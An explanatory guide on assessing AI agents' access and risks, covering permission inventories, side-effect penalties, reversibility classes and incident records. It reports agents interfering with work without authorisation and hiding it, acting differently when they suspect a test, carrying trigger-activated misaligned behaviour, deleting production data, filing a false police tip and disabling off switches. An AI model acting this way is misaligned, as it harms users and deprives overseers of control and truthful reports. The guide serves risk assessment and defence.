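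Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that the model's awareness was hiding urgent problems, citing the good record of a similar, larger model and Haiku 4.5's more limited abilities. In a separate test of secret sabotage, the model's written reasoning generally revealed its intentions, which is reassuring if someone reads it before the action takes effect. Anthropic had also assessed Haiku 4.5 less extensively than its leading models because it did not advance the state of the art, so a company that picks a weaker model may get one that its developer has examined less closely. None of the three scenarios resembled the July 2026 incident in which, Fortune reported, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website.

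More recent tests show that models of similar ability can differ widely in how likely they are to misuse their access. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each of 12 leading models 20 times through a simulated project that the agent had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work without authorisation in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in two and hid nothing. All the models had the same access, so an assessor who looked only at permissions would have missed this difference.

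These figures aren't a fair way to rank models, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and refined this scenario mainly against two models, one of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might have done just as badly in a scenario refined against it. Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, but it hid its interference about as often in those runs as in the others. Awareness of a test doesn't always come with better behavior, so an assessor can't correct for it by adjusting every score in the same direction.

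Small samples also leave the failure rate uncertain. By the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use, a model that does nothing wrong in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,800 runs without a failure. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks and handles 200 tasks a day will fail about once a week. That hardly matters if the failure is a misspelt letter, but it does if a single failure can erase the archive.

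Even 3,800 clean runs are good evidence only if the tests resemble the agent's real work. Betley and colleagues describe models that give misaligned answers only when the request contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Testers who never include the trigger will see nothing wrong, however many tests they run. An assessor can get closer to real conditions by testing the agent on a copy of the company's own system, with ordinary tasks and harmless substitutes for the records. Such tests are good at finding faults that appear consistently but can't establish that a rare fault is absent, so any action that the company could not survive needs a safeguard that works even if the test results were wrong.

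### What the incident records count

Records of real incidents avoid some of the problems of staged tests, but what they include depends on who was looking and for what. Two collections from 2026 are quite different.

METR, which compared the companies' safety frameworks, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). A mid-2026 version contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It scores each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five of the cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs.

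Halamish and Tokarev (2026) work for Cyera, a company that sells security for AI agents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, they drew on 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system did harm with no attacker involved, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software vendor.

| | *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Halamish and Tokarev |
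|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Knowingly acting against the user's intention | Harm relevant to a business, whatever the agent's aim |
| **Cases** | 44 | 344, of which 188 had no attacker |
| **Main sources** | METR's own ability tests and AI companies' reports | Incident databases, press and online forums |
| **Severity depends on** | The oversight needed to stop or detect the agent | The kind of damage done |
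| **Likely gaps** | Older and weaker models, and anything companies did not disclose | Quiet failures that nobody noticed or reported |

METR's list can't show whether weak agents are safe, because nearly all its cases come from leading models. Eighteen come from METR's tests of models that companies had shared with it, and 21 come from Anthropic's system cards for three recent models. The scoring also depends little on the size of the loss. Within each of four tiers, an AI grader gives an act of overreach a higher score if it would have been harder for a person to do. Erasing a company's archive with one instruction might therefore rank low, even if it ruined the company.

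The Cyera count is more useful for assessing a weak agent. In the largest group of severe cases, agents deleted data or code. Halamish and Tokarev report that in almost all of these, a coding agent had access to a command line or code store and could run destructive commands without confirmation. The tools they name, such as Claude Code and Cursor, generally run on capable models, so the cases do not show weak models doing this damage. But the agents did not have to break into anything, and a weaker model with the same access could have issued the same commands.

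Halamish and Tokarev also found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from that December, when, they say, businesses were adopting coding tools that can act unattended. They attribute the increase to these new permissions, not to the release of smarter models.

That may well be right, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. The number of people using such tools presumably grew too, which would produce more incidents even if each agent were as safe as before. Companies may also have granted wider permissions because the models had improved, which would make the two causes hard to separate. Halamish and Tokarev don't report how many agents held which permissions, and without those numbers nobody can work out the incident rate per agent.

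Cyera has a commercial reason to emphasise permissions, which its customers can pay to control, over model behaviour, which they mostly can't change. The sample is also biased, as Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge, because a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a slightly wrong spreadsheet. The categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the text counts 65 deletions while the chart has 69. An AI model sorted the reports before people reviewed them, which might explain some of these discrepancies. The count is still good evidence that agents with ordinary permissions have destroyed valuable things, but it's a poor guide to how often they do.

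In simulations by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o responded to how bad the consequences were, so Halamish and Tokarev go too far when they write that an agent "has the goal and nothing else", without a person's sense of what is reversible or allowed. They also say that none of their cases involved intent to do harm. Many of the agents were probably just mistaken, and others may have been misaligned, but public accounts seldom contain enough detail to tell which.

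### When ability creates access

Strong agents can get beyond their permissions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed that the danger extends to real systems.

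The best reason to measure an agent's ability is to learn whether it can reach systems it has no permission to use. Two agents with the same office account can do the same damage to the archive, whatever their test scores. But if one of them can also break into the payroll system, the company's possible loss includes the payroll. An assessor who can't rule this out should treat the agent as strong and assume that it can reach systems beyond its permissions.

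The developer's published tests of hacking ability are a good place to start, if they cover the same model with the same tools. They are narrower than a general test of intelligence but more useful here, because a model can be excellent at summarising contracts and still be unable to get past a login page. A company with badly kept systems should be more cautious, since an agent needs less skill to get into them.

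Suppliers often replace the model behind a product while the customer's settings stay the same, so an agent that was weak when the assessor approved it may not stay weak. An approval should therefore name the model it covers and lapse when the supplier changes that model.

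## Listing what the agent can reach through its tools and permissions

A weak agent can reach only what people have granted it and what it happens to find, and an assessor can list both. The list takes some care because a company usually writes an agent's instructions in one place and sets its permissions in another. The instructions may mention only answering questions about invoices, while the agent's account can also delete invoices.

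Suppose a heating-repair firm with twelve staff uses an AI agent as a billing assistant. The agent answers customers' questions about their invoices and reminds them when a payment is late.

### From a request to its effect

A customer emails to ask whether the firm has received payment for invoice 1042. The AI model inside the agent only produces text, so it can't open the firm's accounts itself. It relies on a surrounding program, called the host, to run the tools. The host gives the model the customer's email and a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model responds with a short structured request that names the invoice-lookup tool and the number 1042, but nothing happens outside the host until the host acts on that request.

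The host then runs the tool, which sends a query to the firm's accounting service along with a credential, a secret code or token that the service checks to determine what a request is allowed to do. This credential allows reading invoices, so the service returns the record, which shows a payment on 3 March. The host passes the record to the model, which drafts a reply. Sending the reply takes a second tool call, to the mail service, with a different credential.

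*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model only proposes an action, and something outside the model has to decide whether to allow it. In this case the accounting service decides, based only on the credential. It doesn't receive the customer's question or the agent's instructions. If the credential also covers deleting invoices, and the agent has a tool for that, a request to delete invoice 1042 would go through as easily as the lookup did.

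Some credentials set tighter limits than others. A service that accepts a static key can't distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who holds the key. A delegated token, which a user creates to let one program act for them in another, lists the actions it permits. These "scopes" might include reading files or sending mail. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending mail still doesn't limit who receives the mail or what task it serves.

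The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The host requests a list of tools from each connected program, called a server, and then forwards the model's calls to it. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the design to whoever builds the host, so a firm has to check whether its own host asks for a person's approval.

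Independent developers publish many of these tools, and no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully cover its effects, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Because the description may leave something out, an assessor should look in the settings of the service that accepts the credential to find out what the credential allows.

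### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues offer a method for deciding what an agent should be able to reach. It starts with the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it works. An army might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both work in the same environment, but a failure of the second would be far worse. The next step is to examine each affordance and permission.

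| Step | Questions |
|---|---|
| **Deployment context** | What is the system for, and where will it work? Would a failure there be severe, or spread too fast to stop? Has anyone worked through the plausible failures, including those that pass to connected systems? Do the remaining risks outweigh the benefits? |
| **Affordances** | Does the task need this one? What could the system do with it, including things nobody wants? Which permissions limit it? |
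| **Permissions** | Does the task need this one, and how narrow can it be? How much human oversight would be lost, and is the benefit worth it? |

For affordances and permissions alike, the assessor also asks whether the system could talk a poorly informed user into granting more.

Stix and colleagues apply the method to an assistant that manages someone's email. The proposed version can use the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and it may read, send and delete emails and download attachments. Two of these are unnecessary. The assistant can answer email without the internet, because the user can supply any missing information. It also doesn't need to delete emails, because archiving tidies an inbox just as well and lets the user recover the messages.

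They then narrow the remaining access. The assistant gets one folder that only the user can add files to, instead of the whole file system, and a calendar that shows when the user is busy but not why. It may download only less risky types of attachment, or none. Some of these limits make the assistant less useful. If it can read only the current email thread, it can leak less, but it also can't look up what the user promised last month.

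The framework is meant for losses on a national scale, so a repair firm's invoices would never count as high-stakes under it. The firm can substitute its own standard, such as a loss that would leave it unable to pay its staff, and keep the other questions as they are.

Stix and colleagues accept that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal. One obstacle, besides the disagreements among researchers, is that companies define their thresholds for similar abilities differently. In 2025 Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. There is also no agreed way to add up several moderate abilities.

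A list of permissions can soon go out of date, sometimes without anyone at the firm changing a setting. MCP lets a server notify the host when its tools change. Surapani and colleagues call the result tool-set drift, in which an agent that a company approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments. They would require a new approval whenever this happens. Stix and colleagues advise repeating their checklist at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes. Both measures are sensible, but a new approval helps only if somebody notices the change, and regular reviews can miss changes until the next review.

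Connected systems are harder to assess. To answer the checklist's question about whether a failure could spread, the firm has to know what happens inside services it doesn't run. An agent may also pass part of its work to a second agent that has its own credential. Surapani and colleagues warn that limits are often lost in this handover, so a second agent asked only to summarise documents may inherit permission to change them. They recommend recording an agent's access as a graph that covers the tools it can call, the data that can influence it, the other agents it can create, and the person accountable for it.

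A list of permissions also leaves out how much the agent does before anyone checks its work, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call autonomy and grade separately. Two agents can have identical permissions even if one waits for approval at each step and the other runs all night without approval. This is easy to add to the inventory as a note.

Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that limits make a system less useful, so companies will feel growing pressure to relax them as AI improves. There is already evidence that agents are getting tools with more power to change things.

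### What 177,000 tools show

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied the tools that developers publish for agents. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and anything that was not a working server with clearly described tools left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, all published between November 2024 and February 2026.

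Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

Of the published tools, 51% were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. But action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Total monthly downloads also grew, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in early 2026.

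The download figures cover only about a fifth of the servers, and they count installations rather than use. Stein also had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool for reading and nine for acting, most of its downloads count as action even if the agent only reads. The 65% is therefore weak evidence of what agents did, but better evidence of what they could have done, which is what an inventory has to record. The figure may not apply to offices like the repair firm's, since 90% of the downloads were of servers mainly for software development and other IT work.

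To identify high-stakes tools, Stein used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. The AI model matched each tool to a work task, which the database linked to an occupation. People in each occupation had rated, in an O\*NET survey, how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein treated scores above 75 out of 100 as high-stakes. Most action tools scored in the middle range, but finance had more high-stakes tools than expected. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, adds that many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a payment may be irreversible.

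This method can't reliably find high-leverage actions, because it scores the occupation rather than the tool. Stein notes that the medical tools in the collection process images but don't authorise prescriptions, so a high score can overstate what a tool does. A score can also be too low. A tool that deletes files would probably count as medium-stakes computer work, even if the files were a company's only archive.

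Stein names five attributes of tools that widen the range of things agents can do and so amplify risk:

- The tool acts instead of only reading.
- It works in an open environment, such as the web, instead of through one narrow connection.
- It supports high-stakes work.
- People use it widely, across many kinds of work and many countries.
- An AI system helped to write it.

These come from a review of earlier research; Stein did not measure harm. The first three are useful to a firm checking its own agent. Wide use matters more to regulators, because many agents run on the same few models and one faulty update could affect all of them at once. AI authorship is a concern mainly because tools may multiply faster than people can oversee them. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, though that doesn't show that any particular tool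 is less safe.

A grid in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards agency NIST, may make it easier for an assessor to sort tools. The grid classifies tools by whether they can only read, make limited changes or change things freely, and by whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted environment. An agent connected to a single application can make limited changes in a trusted environment, while one that controls a whole computer can make changes freely in an untrusted one. For an agent with that much control, an inventory can do little more than record that it can do whatever the computer's user can.

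### How an inventory goes wrong

An inventory often starts from what the agent is supposed to do, so it misses access that nobody chose to give it. One source is the user's own account. Companies set people's permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An office manager may need the payroll on Friday and the supplier contracts on Monday, so the account has access to both all week. An agent that uses this account to sort the manager's email can also reach the payroll and the contracts.

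A credential may also allow more access than the agent needs, even when the firm created it for that agent. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a file tool that can read and change a user's whole home directory when it needs only one project folder. Excessive permissions were common before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. According to the same paper, excessive permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them mostly never use them.

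That is less true of AI agents. ToolPrivBench, a test described in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), showed that models often choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do, and do so more often after a temporary failure. A billing assistant whose lookup tool times out might turn to a tool that can also edit invoices. It need not be misaligned to do this, but a single wrong instruction could then lead it to change the accounts.

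Access can also grow gradually. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added a way for programs to request further scopes as they need them. This is better than granting everything at the start, but a user who agrees to six small requests over a year may never review everything they have granted. *MCP-38* describes permissions that grow as a server adds features and never shrink when it drops them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly found that published frameworks for AI risk specify who may expand a system's deployment but not who may reduce it. A small firm is likely to have the same gap, because staff ask for access when they can't finish a job without it, and nobody has a similar reason to ask for its removal.

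Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent that can both read a confidential file and send email can send the file to someone outside the firm. Surapani and colleagues consider this one of the main unsolved problems in the field, because most controls check one tool call at a time. An assessor therefore has to read the inventory as a whole after checking each line.

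An agent may be able to reach the same data in several ways. Stein points out that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right token. If a firm removes the dedicated tool but leaves the browser logged in, its inventory gets shorter but the agent can still reach the same files.

Some agents never appear in an inventory because staff connect them without telling anyone, using their own logins or a shared key. Surapani and colleagues call these assistants and scripts shadow agents, and warn that heavy approval procedures encourage them. A twelve-person firm can probably learn more by asking everyone which assistants they use, and promising not to punish anyone for the answer, than by introducing a form.

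### The billing assistant's inventory

The repair firm's assistant has five tools. The office manager wrote down what each credential allows, then compared it with what the job requires.

| Tool | Permission | Task need | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounting service** | Read, create, edit and delete all invoices | Read invoices and due dates | Creating, editing and deleting |
| **Shared mailbox** | Read, send and delete all mail | Read billing questions, write to customers on file | Other mail, other recipients, deleting |
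| **Payment service** | View payments, issue refunds | See whether a customer has paid | Refunds |
| **Company drive** | Read and change every file | Read the price list and the reminder template | All other files, and all changes |
| **Web browser** | Open any site, using the manager's saved logins | None | Everything |

In this example, each excess permission has an ordinary explanation. The accounting service offers only one kind of key, which gives full access. The agent can issue refunds because a colleague added that permission during a busy week in January, and it has stayed on since. Access to the drive and the browser came with the manager's account, which the firm used to set up the assistant.

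The assistant can read every file on the drive and send mail to any address, so it could send personnel records outside the firm, even though no single row of the inventory lists this. One of the files is a list of supplier logins. Nobody granted the assistant access to those accounts, but it could find and use the logins, so the accounts belong in the inventory too. The accounting service also supplies the figures for the firm's tax return, so by editing invoices the assistant could also change the return.

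The third column is the hardest to fill in, because often only the person who used to do a job knows its limits. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested what happens when a firm doesn't write those limits down. In a simulated asset management firm with 38 staff, an agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 of the 415 people in the firm's records were eligible to receive them. During each run, a manager sent six messages pressing for more recipients, but never told the agent to ignore the rules.

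The agent contacted ineligible people in four of 15 runs when its instructions stated who was eligible. (The paper's abstract gives the number as two, but the results section reports that figure for a milder version with three messages.) When the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs and wrote to as many as 220 people. The agent's tools and the law that applied to the firm were the same in both cases.

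Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice, not model capability, determines whether an agent complies. The experiment supports the claim about deployment practice better than the claim about capability. It compared two sets of instructions on DeepSeek's chat model and repeated only the failing condition on GPT-4o, so it can't show how much a more capable model would have helped.

Its results for the contact search are more useful for an inventory. Even with the rules in its instructions, the agent searched for ineligible people in all 15 runs, because the search tool covered every record. Voroshilov found that restricting the tool to eligible contacts prevented unlawful emails by itself. Writing down what the task needs therefore gives the agent clearer instructions and gives whoever sets up the tool a limit to enforce.

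Sometimes a task has no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the scopes that Google publishes for 517 of its programming interfaces and describes cases where either of two permissions would be enough but neither is a narrower version of the other. For example, the billing assistant might be able to answer a question with access to either every customer's invoices or every document about one customer. Counting permissions won't show which option is safer, so the firm has to decide which exposure would be worse.

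The manager should date the inventory and record which model and tools it covers, whether the assistant runs unattended, and who may remove access. A new tool, a new scope on an old credential, or a change in what the firm keeps on its drive makes the inventory out of date. If someone saves the payroll there next month, the assistant will be able to read and change it, even though its permissions will be the same.

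## Recognising actions whose effects are out of proportion

The repair firm's inventory lists everything its billing assistant can do, but few of those actions could do serious harm. If the assistant sends a payment reminder a week early, the firm apologises to one customer. If it deletes every invoice in the accounting service, the firm may no longer know who owes it money. Both actions take about the same work, because for each one the agent only writes a short request naming a tool and its inputs.

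An action's leverage is the harm it causes relative to the skill and effort it takes. These have no common unit, so leverage can be used to rank actions but can't be calculated as a number. An AI agent's actions are easier to rank than a person's, because almost every tool call takes the same small effort. An assessor can therefore rank the agent's actions mainly by the harm each could cause, much as Haddon judged a hazard by its energy.

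The ratio of harm to effort is a poor guide when the harm is small. A misspelt email takes almost no effort, so its leverage might look high, but nobody needs to guard against it. The assessor should first set aside every action whose worst result the firm could easily absorb.

Leverage also depends on an action's inputs. The same tool may delete one duplicate invoice or all the invoices, depending on the list of invoice numbers it is given. An assessor who looks only at how the firm normally uses the tool will think the tool is harmless, so it is better to rate each permission by the largest input it accepts.

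### When correcting the agent later is enough

Companies usually deal with an AI's bad behavior by noticing it and changing the AI. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains that this works when stakes are low, meaning that no small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to retrain it. The AI may behave badly for a while when it meets something new, but retraining changes its behavior before the errors add up to serious harm.

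Christiano's formal version defines ρ (rho) as the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, and k as the number of decisions made before a correction takes effect. Their product, ρk, is roughly the most damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it, and the setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The goal is then to keep the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned AI, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the average shortfall allowed per decision shrinks as T grows.

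Suppose a badly worded reminder costs the repair firm at most $5 in goodwill, the assistant sends 40 a day, and the manager reviews them every five working days. Then ρk is $5 × 200, or $1,000, and a daily review would cut it to $200. But if losing all the invoices would cost $150,000, ρ alone is $150,000. More frequent reviews reduce k, but not below one, because the manager can correct only what the assistant has already done. The firm would probably edit the assistant's instructions instead of retraining the model, but the arithmetic is the same.

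Christiano calls the rest of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes". It covers high-stakes settings, where one or a few decisions can do irreparable damage. The same agent can face both low and high stakes in one afternoon, so an assessor has to decide which applies to each permission separately.

Low stakes don't guarantee a good result. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through many small harms if people can't understand what the AI is doing. An assistant might overcharge every customer by a dollar for years because the manager never recognises any single invoice as an error. The argument also requires that the AI can't quickly corrupt its own retraining. The mathematical guarantee holds only for a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

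### Relative reachability

Christiano's ρ is a limit on the effect of a decision, but an agent can't work out from ρ alone which of its actions come near that limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have tried to measure the effects of actions directly. They wanted the program to avoid damage that nobody had thought to list.

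In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and so breaks a vase in its path. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that is large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the value of the omelette.

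Their penalty is based on which future states of the world the agent can still bring about. It compares the actual state x with a baseline b, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states s. R(b; s) is how easily the agent could reach state s from the baseline, and R(x; s) is how easily it could reach s from where it is now. In the simplest version, which ignores how long it takes to get there, each is 1 if the agent can certainly reach s and 0 if it can't. Because of the maximum with zero, only states that have become harder to reach add to the sum.

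An account that starts with two invoices has four possible states: both invoices, only the first, only the second, or neither. All four are reachable while both invoices exist. If deleted invoices can't be restored, deleting one puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5. Deleting both leaves only the empty account, for a penalty of 3/4, or 0.75. If the service has a recycle bin, the agent can still reach every state after either deletion, so the penalty is 0.

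An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability penalises the greater damage more, but sometimes not by much. With 1,000 invoices, deleting one would put half of all possible states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and deleting all of them would raise the penalty only to almost 1. The formula counts all states equally, regardless of their value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, but someone would then have to make the value judgements the measure was meant to avoid.

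### Attainable utility preservation

A related measure looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it under the name attainable utility preservation. The idea is that an action with a large effect will usually change how well the agent could pursue many different goals, including goals that have nothing to do with its task. Their original formula divides the penalty by a scaling term. The simpler version from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, takes an average:

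adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)|

- s is the current situation and a is the action under consideration.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- n is the number of auxiliary goals, and i stands for each of them in turn.
- Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal.
- Q_i(s, no action) is the same quantity if the agent did nothing at this step.
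- λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose the billing assistant earns reward for removing duplicate invoices. Deleting everything earns slightly more than careful work, because it also removes the duplicates that the assistant would have missed. Goal 1 is answering customers' questions about their invoices, and goal 2 is freeing storage space. With λ set to 1, the invented numbers work out like this:

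| Action | Task reward | Q₁ | Q₂ | Average change | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Delete the duplicates** | 4 | 10 | 5 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | 3.5 |
| **Delete everything** | 6 | 0 | 8 | (10 + 4)/2 = 7 | −1 |

The penalty makes the assistant delete only the duplicates instead of everything. The assistant would still make this choice if storage space were the only auxiliary goal, because deleting the duplicates would score 3 and deleting everything would score 2. Nobody has to tell the assistant that invoices matter, because the large jump in free space is enough to show that something big has happened.

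That jump is a gain, and it counts only because the formula penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues also counted gains because an agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone.

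### Why these measures have stayed in small worlds

The example works only because λ is well chosen. Below about 0.3 the assistant goes back to deleting everything, and above 8 it does nothing. In a real office nobody would know these limits in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents by using scores from separate overseers. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, they object that the original penalty offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety.

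Turner and colleagues' 2020 experiments show both the promise of the method and this difficulty. They tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which the agent can damage patterns of living cells while doing its task. A single auxiliary goal, which the program generated without human help, was enough to reduce the damage. In the hardest of four tasks, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. In another task, the method removed only a quarter of the side effects, and a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting position did much better. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

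Disproportionate effects are harder to recognise in an office than in a game like SafeLife. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form of relative reachability is intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds, which are test worlds the size of a small board game, because it requires comparing every pair of states. Their experiments also relied on a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and a repair firm has no such simulator of its customers.

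"Doing nothing" is also hard to define as a baseline for measuring an agent's effects. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Using the starting position as the baseline causes a different problem. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents penalised this way took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change.

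Delayed effects are another problem. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at the next step and breaks later. A measure that looks only one step ahead misses the damage. For the same reason, one of Turner and colleagues' 2019 agents learned to disable an off switch that would have stopped it two steps later. The version of the measure that looks further ahead needs a model of the future.

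Relative reachability and the original form of attainable utility preservation also work by adding a penalty to an agent's reward. A company that rents a finished model can't influence its training, and can't assume that a misaligned agent would apply the penalty to itself. Overman and Bayati avoid this problem by applying their penalty from outside, as the deployed agent chooses between actions, but somebody then has to supply the overseers.

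### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

For language-model agents, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects when testing an agent, and much less when training it. Several other papers from 2026 drop the attempt to measure every effect and ask whether anyone can reverse an action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for agent actions, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses four such classes. Applied to an office agent, they look like this:

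| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | The action only reads | Looking up an invoice |
| **Exact inverse** | Another action restores the earlier state | Moving an email to the archive folder |
| **Compensation only** | Someone can make up for the action, at a cost | Refunding the wrong customer |
| **No remedy** | The effect is permanent | Sending personal details to a stranger |

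*Revisable by Design* argues that once an agent has taken an action without an exact inverse, a better model or prompt can't make it easier to repair. Only different tools can, such as ones that postpone the irreversible step. A better model might avoid the action, but the assessor can't count on a weak agent to do so.

An action may also change class while the agent is working. *POLAR* (2026), a system for checking tool calls before they run, scores each call by how far it can be reversed. A call that can be undone only within some limit keeps its full score while the limit holds and drops to 0 afterwards. For example, a payment that the firm can cancel only until midnight would then drop to 0. Effects outside the system always score 0.

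Reversibility doesn't measure how much harm an action does, since sending a misspelt email is irreversible but usually harmless. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds scope (whether the effect reaches anyone besides the user) and privilege (whether the action gives someone lasting access). These labels are much cruder than a formula over all future states, but the repair firm's manager could assign them within an hour by reading the settings of five tools.

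### Four accidents that began with a small action

The labels come from researchers' reasoning about what could go wrong. Official accounts document real accidents, including the four below, none of which involved a modern AI agent.

In July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Engineers had since moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was filled. When the server received 212 customer orders on 1 August, it kept sending new orders to the market after the customer orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares,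 and it lost over $460 million.

The harm grew because no automatic limit tied the firm's outgoing orders to its capital. Unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not stop any orders. Staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those as well.

On 28 February 2017 an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, was investigating a slow billing system. The employee was authorised to remove a few servers and followed an established procedure, but entered one input incorrectly and removed too many. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, two central parts of its S3 storage service then needed a full restart. S3 took four hours and 17 minutes to return to normal in the affected region, and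 CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* reported trouble at thousands of websites and apps. AWS gives no figure for the cost. It blames a tool that could remove too much capacity too quickly. Many other services also depended on S3, including AWS's own status page, which it could not update for the first two hours.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of its customers' operating systems. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small configuration file that crashed computers by making the software look for a 21st input where only 20 existed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by the times given in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That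 was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike accepts that it should have released the file in stages. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

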